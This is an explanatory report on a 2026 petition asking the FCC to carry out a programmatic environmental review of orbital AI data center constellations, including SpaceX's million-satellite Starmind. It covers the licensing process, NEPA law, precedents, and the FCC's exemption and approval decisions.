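# The July 2026 petition for an environmental review of orbital data centers, and how the FCC responded

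## Background: data centers in orbit, satellite licensing and environmental review

On July 8, 2026, three US advocacy groups, DarkSky International, Environment America, and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, petitioned the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the country's commercial satellites. In their *Petition to Initiate Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement on Orbital Data Center Applications* (2026), they asked the agency to stop licensing data centers in orbit until it had studied the combined environmental effects of all the proposed fleets. Four applications were then pending, for well over a million satellites in total, while about 15,000 active satellites circled the Earth. On September 30 the FCC's commissioners instead voted to exempt space activities from federal environmental review, as Jewett (2026) reported in *FCC Continues Deregulation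 Push with Environmental Regulations and More Spectrum*. On November 25 the agency approved the largest application, SpaceX's plan for up to one million satellites under the name Starmind.

### Data centers in orbit

An orbital data center is a satellite, or a fleet of satellites, that processes data in orbit using solar power. A constellation is a fleet that one operator runs as a single system. Most satellites until now have relayed signals or taken pictures, and have carried only the computing power needed for that work. Operators of orbital data centers sell the computing itself, mainly to companies that run artificial intelligence.

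The trade publication Via Satellite (2026) summarized the argument for orbital data centers, which is that AI needs power and space offers sunlight and cold. Backers add that building in orbit avoids the local fights over data centers on the ground. The cold of space is only a limited help with cooling, because a vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away. A satellite can shed the heat of its chips only by radiating it, which takes large panels. Via Satellite also relayed a Reuters report that SpaceX had warned its investors that the technology was unproven and might never be profitable. Any estimate of harm from a million satellites is therefore based on what a license would allow, and SpaceX could build far fewer.

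The applicants want to put their satellites in sun-synchronous orbits, where they can get almost unbroken solar power. In an ordinary low Earth orbit (the region up to about 2,000 km above the ground), a satellite can spend around a third of each circuit in the Earth's shadow, running on batteries. Sun-synchronous orbits pass close to the poles, at a tilt of about 98 degrees to the equator for a satellite 700 km up. The Earth bulges slightly at the equator, and the gravity of the bulge slowly turns the plane of a tilted orbit. At the right combination of height and tilt, the plane turns by 0.986 degrees a day, or 360 degrees a year, which matches the Earth's motion around the Sun and keeps the plane at a fixed angle to the Sun all year. If an operator sets that angle so that the satellites fly along the line between day and night, they are in sunlight for more than 99 percent of each orbit,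 according to the petitioners. Astronomers object to the satellites chiefly because, in these orbits, they still reflect sunlight over places where night has already fallen.

### What the FCC decides and what the FAA decides

No single US agency governs activity in space. The FCC became involved with satellites because it regulates radio. According to Pirate Wires, it allocates the frequencies that spacecraft and ground stations use, licenses satellite systems and enforces rules on orbital debris. Orbital data centers are a slightly odd fit for this system because they may rarely use radio. SpaceX told the FCC that its satellites would normally communicate by laser and would transmit by radio only when the laser links had a problem, so usually none would be transmitting by radio at any given moment. They still need radio as a backup for control, so they need an FCC license.

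A company first files an application with a technical description of its system. The Space Bureau, the FCC staff office for satellites, accepts it and opens a comment period, in which opponents may file a "petition to deny". In SpaceX's case, the FCC (2026) took comments until March 6, the company's responses until March 16 and replies until March 23. It received well over a thousand comments. The Bureau then decides most applications itself, under authority delegated by the Commission. *Satellite Licensing Division and Satellite Programs and Policy Division Information* (FCC, 2026), a routine public notice, lists a temporary authorization that SpaceX requested on July 28 and received by July 31. An opponent who loses before the Bureau can ask the commissioners to reverse the decision. DarkSky did so in August over a different project, a sunlight-reflecting satellite from the startup Reflect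 Orbital, according to SatNews' *DarkSky International Petitions Full FCC to Overturn Approval* (2026).

Under 47 U.S.C. 309(a), a section of the Communications Act, the FCC must decide whether granting a license application would serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". Congress did not define those words, and the FCC has read them to cover more than radio interference. In 2022 it relied on the public interest to adopt a standard that satellites should leave orbit within five years of the end of their mission, down from 25 under the older guideline. In April 2026, as the petitioners point out, it accepted that a satellite operator's efforts to limit light pollution count in the operator's favor under the same test. So the FCC can weigh environmental harm in a licensing decision even if no environmental statute requires it to.

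It is unclear how much the FCC will weigh the public interest in each application. Two weeks after the petition arrived, the three commissioners unanimously replaced the old satellite rules, Part 25 of the FCC's regulations, with a new Part 100. The FCC (2026) described the result as a "licensing assembly line". The new rules set fixed, "bright-line" criteria for when an application serves the public interest and reserve closer review for exceptional circumstances. If an application meets the criteria, its opponents must first show that the case is exceptional to get closer review.

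A license also carries conditions, and the FCC can grant less than a company asks for. When it approved 7,500 more of SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites in January 2026, it put off a decision on another 14,988, including all those meant to fly above 600 km. It also required SpaceX to have half of the authorized second-generation satellites in orbit and working by December 1, 2028, and the rest by December 2031, according to KSL's *FCC approves SpaceX plan to deploy an additional 7,500 Starlink satellites*. Such deadlines stop a company from holding orbits and frequencies it does not use. Starmind has much more time. Its first satellite is due by 2033, according to Aviation Week's *FCC Greenlights SpaceX Plan For Orbital Data Centers*, and the full million by 2040, according to Inquisitr's *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites* (2026).

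The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses rocket launches and reentries. Before issuing a license, it reviews the environmental effects, mainly those of rocket exhaust and the danger from debris. DeMarchi (2025), a policy analyst at The Aerospace Corporation, explains in *How NEPA Applies to U.S. Space Activities* that these reviews often end in a finding of no significant impact. In August 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, to eliminate or speed up as many of these reviews as the law allows.

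Much of the dispute involves a gap, or overlap, between the authority of the FAA and that of the FCC. Nearly all satellites end by falling back into the atmosphere, where most of their mass burns up. The FAA has authority over launches and reentries, but DeMarchi notes, citing the Government Accountability Office (GAO, the audit office of Congress), that the FAA has no jurisdiction over a satellite's return once the satellite has separated from its launch vehicle, whether or not the operator planned the return. The FAA therefore assesses neither the debris nor the emissions, and unless the FCC studies them, neither licensing agency does. In *Orbital Data Centers Could Put National Environmental Policy Act to the Test* (2026), attorneys at the law firm Morgan Lewis still expect the FAA's separate authority over launches and reentries to make it harder to attribute their effects to an FCC license.

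### Four levels of environmental review

The petitioners invoke the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which became law on January 1, 1970. It requires a federal agency that proposes a "major Federal action" to determine whether the action will significantly affect the human environment and, if so, to study the effects before acting. Actions outside that definition need no study under NEPA. Granting a permit to a private company can be a major federal action. The petitioners say that granting a satellite license is one, while the FCC's September rule is based on the position that it is not.

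The amount of study required for a covered action rises with the expected harm. The lowest level is the categorical exclusion, in which an agency decides once that a whole class of actions normally has no significant effect, and then skips the study for each one. An action in an excluded class still gets a closer look in "extraordinary circumstances". Before September 2026, the FCC's rules put almost everything it licensed, including satellites, under one broad exclusion.

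The next level of review, the environmental assessment, is a short study for cases where the agency expects no significant effect or does not know whether there will be one. At the FCC, the applicant writes the assessment, and the agency reviews it and makes its own finding. An assessment leads either to a "finding of no significant impact", which ends the review, or to a decision to prepare the full study.

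That full study is the environmental impact statement. It has to cover:

- the reasonably foreseeable effects of the action, including the harm that nobody can avoid;
- a reasonable range of alternatives, one of which is to do nothing;
- the trade-off between short-term use of the environment and its long-term productivity;
- any resources that the action would commit for good.

The public can see the statement and take part in the review. The process can take months (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Rolls Back Environmental Reviews to Speed Wireless Deployments*), and for large projects it has often taken years.

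A programmatic review applies the same method more broadly. The statute defines it as a study of the effects of "a policy, program, plan, or group of related actions", and an agency can then rely on it when reviewing each project in the group. In 2024, for example, the Bureau of Land Management completed one for future solar plants on public land across eleven western states. The petitioners want a programmatic impact statement for orbital data centers. Particles from burning satellites and light in the night sky add up across different companies' fleets, and an agency that reviews applications one at a time could find the effects of each acceptable without ever assessing their combined effect.

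NEPA requires agencies to study environmental harm but does not forbid it. The Supreme Court repeated in 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, that NEPA is a "purely procedural statute". An agency can publish an impact statement that predicts serious damage and still approve the project. A review helps opponents indirectly because it takes time, puts facts on the public record, and makes the agency consider alternatives such as a smaller first fleet or a lower orbit. The FCC would also have to explain why a license serves the public interest despite any damage its own review predicted.

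The FCC has focused mostly on the cost of environmental review. The draft of its September rule, *Modernizing the Commission's National Environmental Policy Act Rules* (2026), relied on a study from CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association. The study estimated that the old environmental and historic-preservation rules would cost mobile providers more than $2.2 billion over ten years and delay new services by about five months. Those estimates cover mobile networks on the ground. Satellite operators had little of that cost to save because the FCC had long excused them from review.

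The FCC was already rewriting its NEPA rules when the petition was filed. For decades the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, had issued NEPA regulations for the whole government. It withdrew them in February 2025 and confirmed the withdrawal in January 2026, which left each agency to write its own. In August 2025 the FCC had proposed treating operations in space as outside NEPA's scope, and it was still considering that proposal when the petitioners asked for the most extensive kind of review.

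### The petitioners

DarkSky International campaigns against light pollution and certifies places with good night skies, including thirty-four units of the US National Park Service. Environment America is a federation of state environmental groups. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility supports government workers who raise environmental concerns about their own agencies. Earthjustice, a nonprofit that represents environmental groups in court, wrote and filed the petition for these groups. In the accompanying press release, *Coalition Calls for Rigorous Federal Review of Space-Based Data Center Proposals*, senior attorney Jan Hasselman said Earthjustice would sue if necessary to make the FCC comply.

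### Timeline, January to December 2026

- January 30: SpaceX applies to the FCC for up to one million orbital data centers.
- February 4: The Space Bureau accepts SpaceX's application and opens it to comment.
- February 4: The startup Starcloud files the second application.
- March 6: DarkSky and the American Astronomical Society file objections to SpaceX's plan.
- March 19: Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company, files the third application.
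- May 11: Cowboy Space Corporation files the fourth.
- July 8: Earthjustice files the petition for a programmatic review.
- July 22: The FCC adopts Part 100, its new satellite licensing rules.
- September 9: The FCC publishes the draft of its new NEPA rules.
- September 30: The commissioners vote to exempt space activities from environmental review.
- November 25: The FCC approves Starmind, the first US authorization for a network designed to process data in orbit.
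- November 26: Environmental groups and astronomers denounce the approval, as Common Dreams' *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval* (2026) records.
- December 7: Opponents in the US and abroad are looking for ways to overturn the license, Pultarova (2026) reports in *Pollution and collision risks*.

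## The satellites that companies asked to launch

Between January 30 and May 11, 2026, four American companies asked the FCC for licenses to run data centers in orbit, using a total of 1,159,600 satellites. The petition from DarkSky International, Environment America, and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility covers all four applications.

| Company | System | Filed in 2026 | Satellites (up to) | Altitude |
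|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Starmind | January 30 | 1,000,000 | 500–2,000 km |
| Starcloud | Starcloud | February 4 | 88,000 | 600–850 km |
| Blue Origin | Project Sunrise | March 19 | 51,600 | 500–1,800 km |
| Cowboy Space | Stampede | May 11 | 20,000 | 700–1,000 km |
| Total | | | 1,159,600 | |

The four proposed fleets would have about 77 times as many satellites as the roughly 15,000 now in orbit. SpaceX accounts for 86 percent of the total, but the other three fleets together would outnumber today's satellites ten to one.

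All four companies want to use solar power in orbit to run computers, mainly for AI. SpaceX described its fleet as a first step towards a "Kardashev II-level civilization", which the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) defines in a footnote as a society that can use all the energy of its star. *Another 'Star' is born* (Wall, 2026) reported that SpaceX chose the name Starmind only in June. Starcloud, a startup founded in 2024, wants to test its first satellites at lower altitudes than the rest. Blue Origin's application, which is 14 pages long according to GeekWire, proposes 300 to 1,000 satellites in each orbital plane. Cowboy Space, whose founder co-founded the stock-trading company Robinhood, talks about building a power grid in space and plans its first launch for 2028.

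At full size, between 40 and 60 percent of SpaceX's satellites would fly in sun-synchronous orbits that are almost always in sunlight. In a letter of May 29, SpaceX gave the FCC six groups of orbits at altitudes between 550 and 1,002 km, three sun-synchronous and three tilted at about 30 degrees to the equator. The maximum numbers for the six groups add up to 1,198,120 satellites, but SpaceX still asked for one million in total, which leaves it some freedom to choose the mix. According to CleanTechnica (2026), SpaceX wants the sun-synchronous satellites for customers who need constant computing, and the lower-tilt satellites for peaks in demand.

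### Replacing a million satellites

To keep a fleet at full size, an operator has to replace satellites as they retire. The number of replacements each year is the size of the fleet divided by the average life of a satellite. With the five-year life that DarkSky assumed, SpaceX would launch and retire 200,000 satellites a year. If all the retired satellites fell back into the atmosphere, one would reenter every 2.6 minutes. All four fleets together would retire about 232,000 a year, or one every 2.3 minutes. These rates apply only once a fleet is complete, and a ten-year life would halve them.

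However, SpaceX may not bring every satellite down. In the May letter, it committed to atmospheric reentry only for satellites below 600 km, of which there would be at most 199,880. It asked for permission to dispose of the higher ones in other ways, such as moving them to higher Earth orbits or into orbit around the Sun. If it kept all of the higher satellites from reentering, about 40,000 satellites a year would still reenter, or one every 13 minutes. SpaceX would still have to launch 200,000 replacements a year. By comparison, it has launched a little over 10,000 Starlink satellites in total.

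### Later applications and where they stand

A fifth company, a startup called Orbital, applied shortly before the petition, but the petitioners did not include it. Orbital asked the FCC for up to 100,000 satellites, according to *Стартап Orbital предложил запустить до 100 000 дата-центровых спутников* (Darth Sahara, 2026), published July 4 on the Russian technology site iXBT. Each satellite would have up to 100 kW of power, for 10 GW in total. Orbital's fleet would bring the total across the five applications to 1,259,600 satellites.

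Google may also apply. It is developing Project Suncatcher and hopes to launch a prototype around 2027, but it had not filed a formal application for the full system when the petitioners wrote. Smith (2026) reports in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* that the Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, listed nine companies with such plans in late November, five of them American. Smith also reports that SpaceX's application was the only one the FCC had approved by November 25, which left Starcloud, Blue Origin, Cowboy Space and Orbital without licenses for their fleets.

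### What a Starmind satellite looks like

SpaceX showed its first design, AI1, in June 2026. The satellite would be 20 m tall and 70 m across with its solar panels open, wider than a Boeing 747-8, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026). Jin's *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт* (2026) reports that the span had grown to more than 75 m by October. This version's panels would produce over 250 kW, a fifth more than those of the International Space Station.

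SpaceX's May letter is the only one of its filings that gives a satellite's mass. For its collision calculations below 600 km, SpaceX used a 3,000 kg satellite with a total area of 800 square meters, about the size of three tennis courts. The solar arrays make up 700 square meters of that, and the body and radiator make up the other 100.

The computing power each satellite would supply is less clear. Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) gave 150 kW for the June design. Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) put the whole fleet at 120 GW, enough for tens of millions of advanced AI chips, or 120 kW per satellite. Both figures are well below the target in SpaceX's application, which Converge Digest reported as 100 kW per tonne launched, or 300 kW for a three-tonne satellite. The October panels come closer,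 at about 83 kW per tonne, if the mass has not changed.

In January SpaceX had provided almost none of this. According to CleanTechnica, the application had little on the satellites' size or mass, and no launch schedule or cost estimate. *Technical Information to Supplement Schedule S*, an attachment to the application, says that SpaceX would build different versions of the satellite for different orbits and had not yet chosen its disposal orbits. Converge Digest noted that SpaceX also did not disclose which chips it would use. SpaceX filled some of the gaps in its May letter, but only after FCC staff had told it that required information on debris was missing. The letter gave collision figures only for the orbits below 600 km, where at most a fifth of the fleet would fly. SpaceX promised the rest before it launched to the higher orbits. NASA told the FCC that it lacked the details to judge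 whether the disposal plans could work at this scale.

These gaps affect every estimate of environmental harm. The amount of metal that burns up depends on the satellites' mass and materials, and their brightness depends on their size, shape and surface. All four companies promised to limit brightness, but none explained how in its application.

### The waivers SpaceX asked for

SpaceX also asked the FCC to waive several of its usual rules, mainly these three:

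- **Processing rounds.** The FCC normally considers applications for the same frequencies together, so that the first company to apply cannot shut out the others.
- **Deployment deadlines.** A company must have half of its satellites in orbit within six years of getting its license, and all of them within nine.
- **Surety bond.** Most license holders must post a bond, which rises from $1 million to $5 million, as security for meeting the deadlines.

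The normal deadlines would have been almost impossible to meet with a million satellites. SpaceX would have had to place 500,000 in orbit in six years, or about 228 every day.

SpaceX's *Waiver Requests* (2026), however, based the company's case on its use of radio. SpaceX said its satellites would use radio only as a backup and would neither interfere with other systems nor claim protection from interference. It argued that it therefore could not hoard frequencies or keep competitors out, and that deadlines and a bond would serve no purpose. It pointed out that the FCC had proposed dropping both requirements for systems licensed outside a processing round. Starcloud asked for a waiver of the processing round on much the same grounds.

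Amazon was the only competitor to oppose SpaceX's requests to waive the processing round and the bond. It called the plan speculative "warehousing" and argued that so large a fleet could shut others out of orbits as well as frequencies. SpaceX replied that it claimed no exclusive right to any orbit, and that the FCC had waived the processing round for some of Amazon's frequencies weeks earlier, without Amazon asking.

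SpaceX's argument is convincing for frequencies but weaker for orbits, because a satellite takes up room whether or not it transmits. Without a deadline, SpaceX could have held permission for a million satellites indefinitely while other companies had to plan around them. The FCC eventually set deadlines much later than its rules normally require.

### The case for orbit

The companies begin their case with the problems of data centers on the ground, which face local opposition and need land, large amounts of electricity and often water for cooling. Blue Origin told the FCC that orbital data centers could meet an "insatiable demand for AI" while operating "independently of Earth-based constraints".

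SpaceX made the fullest version of the argument in March, in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026). It argued that satellites in near-constant sunlight would need no power from the grid, and so no new power plants or transmission lines. They would shed their heat by radiation and use no water. SpaceX concluded that orbital data centers were the cheapest and most sustainable way to expand computing, and said it had studied the question extensively. But it gave no emissions figures for data centers in orbit or on the ground. The figures for orbit would have to include building and launching the satellites and replacing them every few years. SpaceX also said it would start with far fewer satellites than the license allowed, so that it could measure their effects on the atmosphere before adding more. It did not say how many it would start with, or what result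 would make it stop adding them.

### Cost, cooling and launches

Outside observers doubted the economics from the start, and Tech Times called them unproven when SpaceX presented AI1. *SpaceX’s Million‑Satellite Ambition*, from the business consultancy Forrester, questioned the timing of the application, which arrived alongside other company news. SpaceX had a financial reason to present large plans. It showed AI1 shortly before its initial public offering, and Ars Technica wrote in July that the company had staked most of its future value on orbital data centers.

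Cooling looks difficult but possible. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the heat a surface can radiate rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. At 77°C, an ideal surface radiates about 850 watts per square meter, so a satellite running at 120 kW would need about 140 square meters of radiating surface, and one running at 150 kW about 175. The body and radiator in the May letter would have a combined 200 square meters if both sides radiated, which is just enough for either. At 250 kW the satellite would need about 290 square meters, so SpaceX would have to make the radiators larger or run them hotter. Radiators also absorb heat from the Sun and the Earth, so the actual area needed is somewhat higher in each case.

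Launch capacity is the bigger obstacle. If each satellite weighed three tonnes, 200,000 replacements a year would weigh 600,000 tonnes. At 100 tonnes per rocket, SpaceX would need 6,000 launches a year, about 16 a day. It is counting on Starship, its large reusable rocket, which it says will eventually carry "millions of tons of mass per year" to orbit. When SpaceX applied, Starship had made 11 test flights since 2023 and had not put a payload in orbit, according to IEEE ComSoc's *SpaceX FCC filing to launch up to 1M LEO satellites* (2026).

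None of this rules out a much smaller fleet. Ten thousand Starmind satellites, one percent of the number SpaceX requested, would form a large data center, supplying more than a gigawatt at the June figures.

### How the rivals opposed one another

Some of the sharpest objections came from companies with their own satellite plans. On March 6 Amazon, which is building an internet constellation called Leo, asked the FCC to reject SpaceX's application. It argued that SpaceX was unlikely to build the fleet, and that if it did, a "wall of satellites" would obstruct other companies' launches. Blue Origin, which like Amazon was founded by Jeff Bezos, was milder. It agreed that several operators could share low Earth orbit, but wanted SpaceX's license to state that it gave no right to particular orbits.

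SpaceX answered that its satellites would occupy only 0.005 percent of the space between 500 and 2,000 km. It imagined a tube one kilometer wide along each orbital plane and added up the volumes. The arithmetic is right, but the result is little help in judging the effect on launches or the risk of collisions, because the tubes cross one another, the satellites move through them at more than 7 km a second, and a rocket headed for a higher orbit has to pass through every layer below it.

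SpaceX also attacked Amazon's record. Amazon had a license for 3,236 satellites, had launched about 180 by SpaceX's count, and was asking for more time. FCC chairman Brendan Carr had made a similar point on X on March 11, while the FCC was still considering SpaceX's application. He wrote that Amazon should worry about falling roughly 1,000 satellites short of its own deadline instead of filing petitions against companies that were launching thousands.

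On March 19, less than two weeks after commenting on SpaceX's plan, Blue Origin applied for 51,600 data center satellites. Broadband Breakfast's *Blue Origin Submits Satellite Application for Space-Based Data Centers* (2026) noted the contrast with Amazon's position. The next day, SpaceX sent the FCC a copy of Amazon's petition against Starmind and asked it to apply the same arguments to Blue Origin. In May, SpaceX added that Blue Origin had given inconsistent information about its operations, and that its antenna design was inefficient and could cause harmful interference.

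Viasat, a satellite internet company, opposed both SpaceX and Starcloud over radio interference and the risk of collisions. SpaceX said Viasat had wrongly assumed that all the Starmind satellites would transmit by radio at once. SpaceX then asked the FCC to cancel Viasat's licenses, accusing Viasat of using some frequencies without authorization for more than seven years.

These companies were protecting their own businesses, so each had reason to exaggerate the others' faults. The petitioners still cited the companies' filings to show that even competing applicants had told the FCC that important information was missing.

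## What the petition asked for and on what legal grounds

In their 28-page petition, DarkSky International, Environment America, and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility asked the FCC to pause licensing of orbital data centers for a joint review. They wanted the review to cover the four pending applications and any similar ones filed later. They did not ask the FCC to reject the projects permanently.

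The petitioners also wanted the review to include Google's Project Suncatcher, if Google applied, and all the orbiting mirrors Reflect Orbital planned. Reflect Orbital had applied for only one mirror but hoped to have 50,000 by 2035.

### Earlier objections, one application at a time

Two of the three groups had been objecting for months. In February DarkSky published an open letter calling on SpaceX to conduct a full environmental review. On March 6 it told the FCC that SpaceX had not committed to any measures to reduce the harm or shown that such measures were technically possible. DarkSky and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) both filed objections to Blue Origin's plan on April 20. Starcloud had answered its critics by offering more transparency, license conditions and further study, but DarkSky pointed out in May that the study would begin only after the FCC had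 approved the satellites.

PEER's lawyers concentrated on the law in *Comment – NEPA and SpaceX Orbital Data Centers* (2026), which they filed on March 6. One of them, Dinah Bear, had been general counsel of the White House's Council on Environmental Quality. SpaceX replied that NEPA did not apply to its satellites and that, if it did, their effects would not justify even an environmental assessment. It also questioned whether reflected sunlight could count as an environmental effect, and said the FAA already reviewed launches.

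PEER's *Reply to Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to comments* (2026), filed on March 23, answered each point. On sunlight, PEER noted that the FCC had examined reflections from SpaceX's satellites in a 2024 license decision and imposed conditions to limit them. It also cited a 2019 case in which a federal appeals court required an impact statement for a power line across the James River in Virginia, largely because the line would spoil historic views. That case helps show that a damaged view can be a significant effect, although it involved one protected stretch of river rather than the whole sky. On launches, PEER said the FAA does not study how satellites in operation affect the United States, so an FCC review would not repeat the FAA's work. It suggested that the two agencies prepare a joint review.

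SpaceX had also accused PEER of wanting the FCC to deny the license after a wasteful review. PEER said it had taken no position on whether the FCC should approve the project.

### Three routes to an answer

In July the petitioners submitted the same document under three procedures, which place different duties on the FCC.

The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions, requires an agency to respond to a petition within a "reasonable time", but it sets no deadline in days or months and does not require the agency to agree. If the agency refuses, it must say so promptly and briefly explain why. The FCC could raise a technical objection, because the petitioners filed under a section that covers requests to issue, change or repeal a rule, and an impact statement is not a rule. Even a refusal would be useful to the petitioners, because they could challenge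 it in court. If the FCC did not reply, they could ask a court to order it to.

The petitioners have stronger support in an FCC regulation, 47 C.F.R. 1.1307(c), which applies to actions that the FCC normally excludes from environmental study. Anyone can file a petition explaining in detail why a particular action needs study anyway, and the bureau handling the application must consider the concerns. If the bureau finds that the action "may" have a significant environmental impact, it must require the applicant to prepare an environmental assessment. PEER had already invoked this regulation against SpaceX in March. To show that the satellites may have such an impact, the petitioners summarized research on light, air pollution and debris. They also argued that the satellites would affect wilderness areas, endangered species and Indian religious sites, all of which the FCC's regulations list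 as reasons for an assessment.

The petitioners also asked the FCC to treat their filing as a petition to deny each license until the agency had complied with NEPA. If the FCC grants a license despite a valid petition to deny, the Communications Act requires it to explain in writing how it resolved every substantial issue. But the FCC had announced a March 6 deadline for petitions against SpaceX's application, so this one was four months late. The FCC can treat a late petition as an informal objection, which gives the filer fewer rights. The delay mattered less because DarkSky and PEER had both filed comments on SpaceX's plan by the deadline.

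Finally, the petitioners asked the FCC to add the petition and all related material to the official record of every application. Courts normally judge an agency's decision on that record, so having the material there would be useful if the petitioners later sued.

### The argument for one joint review

The petitioners' main authority for a joint review is *Kleppe v. Sierra Club*, a 1976 case in which environmental groups wanted one impact statement for coal mining across the Northern Great Plains. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote that when several proposals with a "cumulative or synergistic" impact on a region are pending before an agency at the same time, "their environmental consequences must be considered together". The orbital data center applications fit that description well, because all four were pending in July, their orbits overlap, and the light and particles from each fleet would add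 to those from the others.

But the environmental groups lost. The Court found that the government had a national coal-leasing program and was making decisions on individual mines, but had no plan for the region, so there was nothing regional to study. The groups also argued that the mines were so closely related that they needed a joint statement even without a plan. The Court left that judgment to the agencies, which have the technical expertise, and said challengers would have to show that a refusal was arbitrary. *NEPA Off the Top* (1976), a legal commentary published that August, concluded that the ruling had undercut attempts to expand the use of programmatic statements.

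Some footnotes in *Kleppe* also work against the petitioners. The Court gave no weight to the mines' similar methods, so it is not enough that all the satellites are data centers. It said an impact statement has to cover only actual proposals, which weakens the case for including Google's project and Reflect Orbital's later mirrors. It also said an agency may approve one project before finishing a joint statement if that project has its own adequate impact statement. That counts against a pause on every license, but it would not have helped SpaceX, because nobody had prepared an impact statement for Starmind.

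On the facts, the petitioners have a better case than the groups in *Kleppe* did. The coal region had only 30 active or proposed mines across 90,000 square miles, few of them within 50 miles of another, and the government said their water supplies were separate. The satellites would share the same orbits, and those that reentered would burn up in the same atmosphere, so the FCC would find it harder to justify reviewing them separately. But Morgan Lewis notes that in *Seven County*, the 2025 NEPA decision, the Supreme Court emphasized substantial deference to agencies on the scope and detail of their reviews.

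The petitioners acknowledge that the FCC may have no "program" for orbital data centers, but say that the label does not matter. They are probably right. The passage in *Kleppe* on pending proposals does not depend on there being a program, and Congress's 2023 amendments to NEPA define a programmatic study to include one on a "group of related actions". The amendments let an agency rely on a programmatic study it already has, but do not specify when it must prepare one, so they give less support to the claim that the FCC must do so.

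For decades, federal regulations filled that gap. The 1978 version required a single impact statement for some separate but related actions. The petitioners cite four rulings from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, including one that required a joint review of several timber sales in the same area. But the Ninth Circuit's test for "connected", "cumulative" or "similar" actions came from the regulations that the White House withdrew in 2025. The petitioners now call those regulations a "useful guide", which is much weaker than a legal requirement.

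They also list five joint reviews by other agencies. Besides the 2024 review of solar plants on public land, these covered:

- NASA's plan to bring samples back from Mars (2023);
- the Department of Agriculture's rules on genetically engineered organisms (2020);
- habitat restoration by the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (2015);
- energy corridors on federal land in eleven western states (2008).

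These examples show that joint reviews are practical, even for complicated subjects. But they are poor evidence that the FCC must conduct one, because each agency was studying its own plans or rules, or government-owned land, rather than deciding a batch of private applications for satellite licenses.

The petitioners argued that a joint review would also save work, because the FCC could keep its reviews of each constellation short. The FCC could draw on NASA, the FAA and the Departments of Defense, Energy, Commerce and State, and take account of satellites that other countries are likely to launch. The applicants would also benefit from the shorter reviews, but they would have to wait for the joint one first.

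### The bird case: *American Bird Conservancy v. FCC*

The closest precedent is a case the FCC lost. On August 26, 2002, the American Bird Conservancy and the Forest Conservation Council asked the FCC for a programmatic environmental impact statement on communications towers along the Gulf Coast, because migrating birds were dying in collisions with the towers. The groups also asked the FCC to consult the Fish and Wildlife Service about endangered species, take steps under the Migratory Bird Treaty Act to reduce the deaths, and announce tower applications early enough for the public to comment.

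The FCC opened a nationwide inquiry in 2003 and received more than 250 comments. Environmental groups estimated that towers killed between 4 million and 50 million birds a year, and the industry said such claims were exaggerated. By April 2005 the FCC still had not answered the petition, so the two groups asked a court to order it to respond. In 2006, five days after the judges heard arguments, the FCC refused to prepare the impact statement. It said that the evidence of harm was not specific enough and that scientists disagreed about the effect of towers on birds.

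The groups went back to court. In *American Bird Conservancy v. FCC* (2008), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to the FCC, overturned the refusal by two votes to one. Section 1.1307(c) requires an assessment when an action "may" have a significant impact, but the FCC had demanded proof that it would. The judges held that the conflicting studies supported requiring an assessment, because the conflict confirmed that the towers might be doing significant harm. The FCC therefore had to require at least an environmental assessment before it could refuse a programmatic impact statement.

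The court also found that the FCC had not properly explained its refusal to consult the Fish and Wildlife Service. It called the FCC's system of public notice a "Catch-22" because the agency announced tower applications only after approving them. The groups lost on one point, as the court let the FCC postpone the question about the Migratory Bird Treaty Act. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, who now sits on the Supreme Court, dissented. He would have dismissed the case as premature because the FCC's nationwide inquiry was still under way.

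The FCC took almost four more years to act on the ruling. Its order of December 9, 2011, summarized in the FCC's *National Environmental Policy Act Compliance for Proposed Tower Registrations*, let the public comment on proposed towers before companies applied to register them. The order also required an environmental assessment for every tower over 450 feet until the FCC completed a programmatic analysis and wrote new rules. According to the FCC's *Antenna Structure Registration*, the notice process covers new towers and some changes to existing ones. The groups had waited more than nine years for these measures, while the FCC approved Starmind 140 days after it received the petition on orbital data centers.

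The 2008 ruling gives the petitioners a strong answer if the FCC says the science is too uncertain. It gives weaker support to their request that the FCC skip the assessment and prepare a full impact statement. They argue that their evidence is far stronger than the evidence on birds, and they quote a line from the ruling that an agency must prepare a full statement if significant impacts "might" result. But the court did not order a full statement for the towers. The FCC's regulations required one only if the assessment showed that an action "will" have a significant effect, and Kavanaugh wrote in a footnote that he did not read the majority as changing that standard.

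If a court applied the ruling directly to satellites, it would probably require an assessment, which SpaceX and the other applicants would write themselves. The ruling also enforced a regulation that the FCC was already rewriting when the petition arrived. The towers were in the United States, so the judges did not have to decide whether NEPA covers activities in orbit.

### The alternatives and license conditions

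In addition to their NEPA argument, the petitioners argued that the FCC could not decide whether the licenses were in the public interest without knowing how the satellites would affect the environment and whether smaller fleets would be enough. They pointed out that no applicant had shown that it needed tens of thousands of satellites, let alone a million, to meet demand.

The petitioners wanted the FCC to compare the proposals with several alternatives, including licensing nothing and starting with prototypes or a much smaller fleet, from a handful of satellites to several hundred. They also wanted it to compare lower orbits with higher ones, sun-synchronous orbits with less steeply tilted ones, and different satellite designs and orientations. This could be valuable because the best orbit for one purpose may be bad for another. Sun-synchronous orbits, for example, are good for solar power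 but bad for astronomy.

The petition also lists measures that the FCC could study and then write into the licenses:

- a brightness limit of magnitude 7 or fainter, the threshold set by the International Astronomical Union;
- removal from orbit within two years of the end of a satellite's mission, instead of five;
- licensing in stages, with a review of the measured effects before each new batch;
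- enforceable limits on stray radio emissions from the computers on board;
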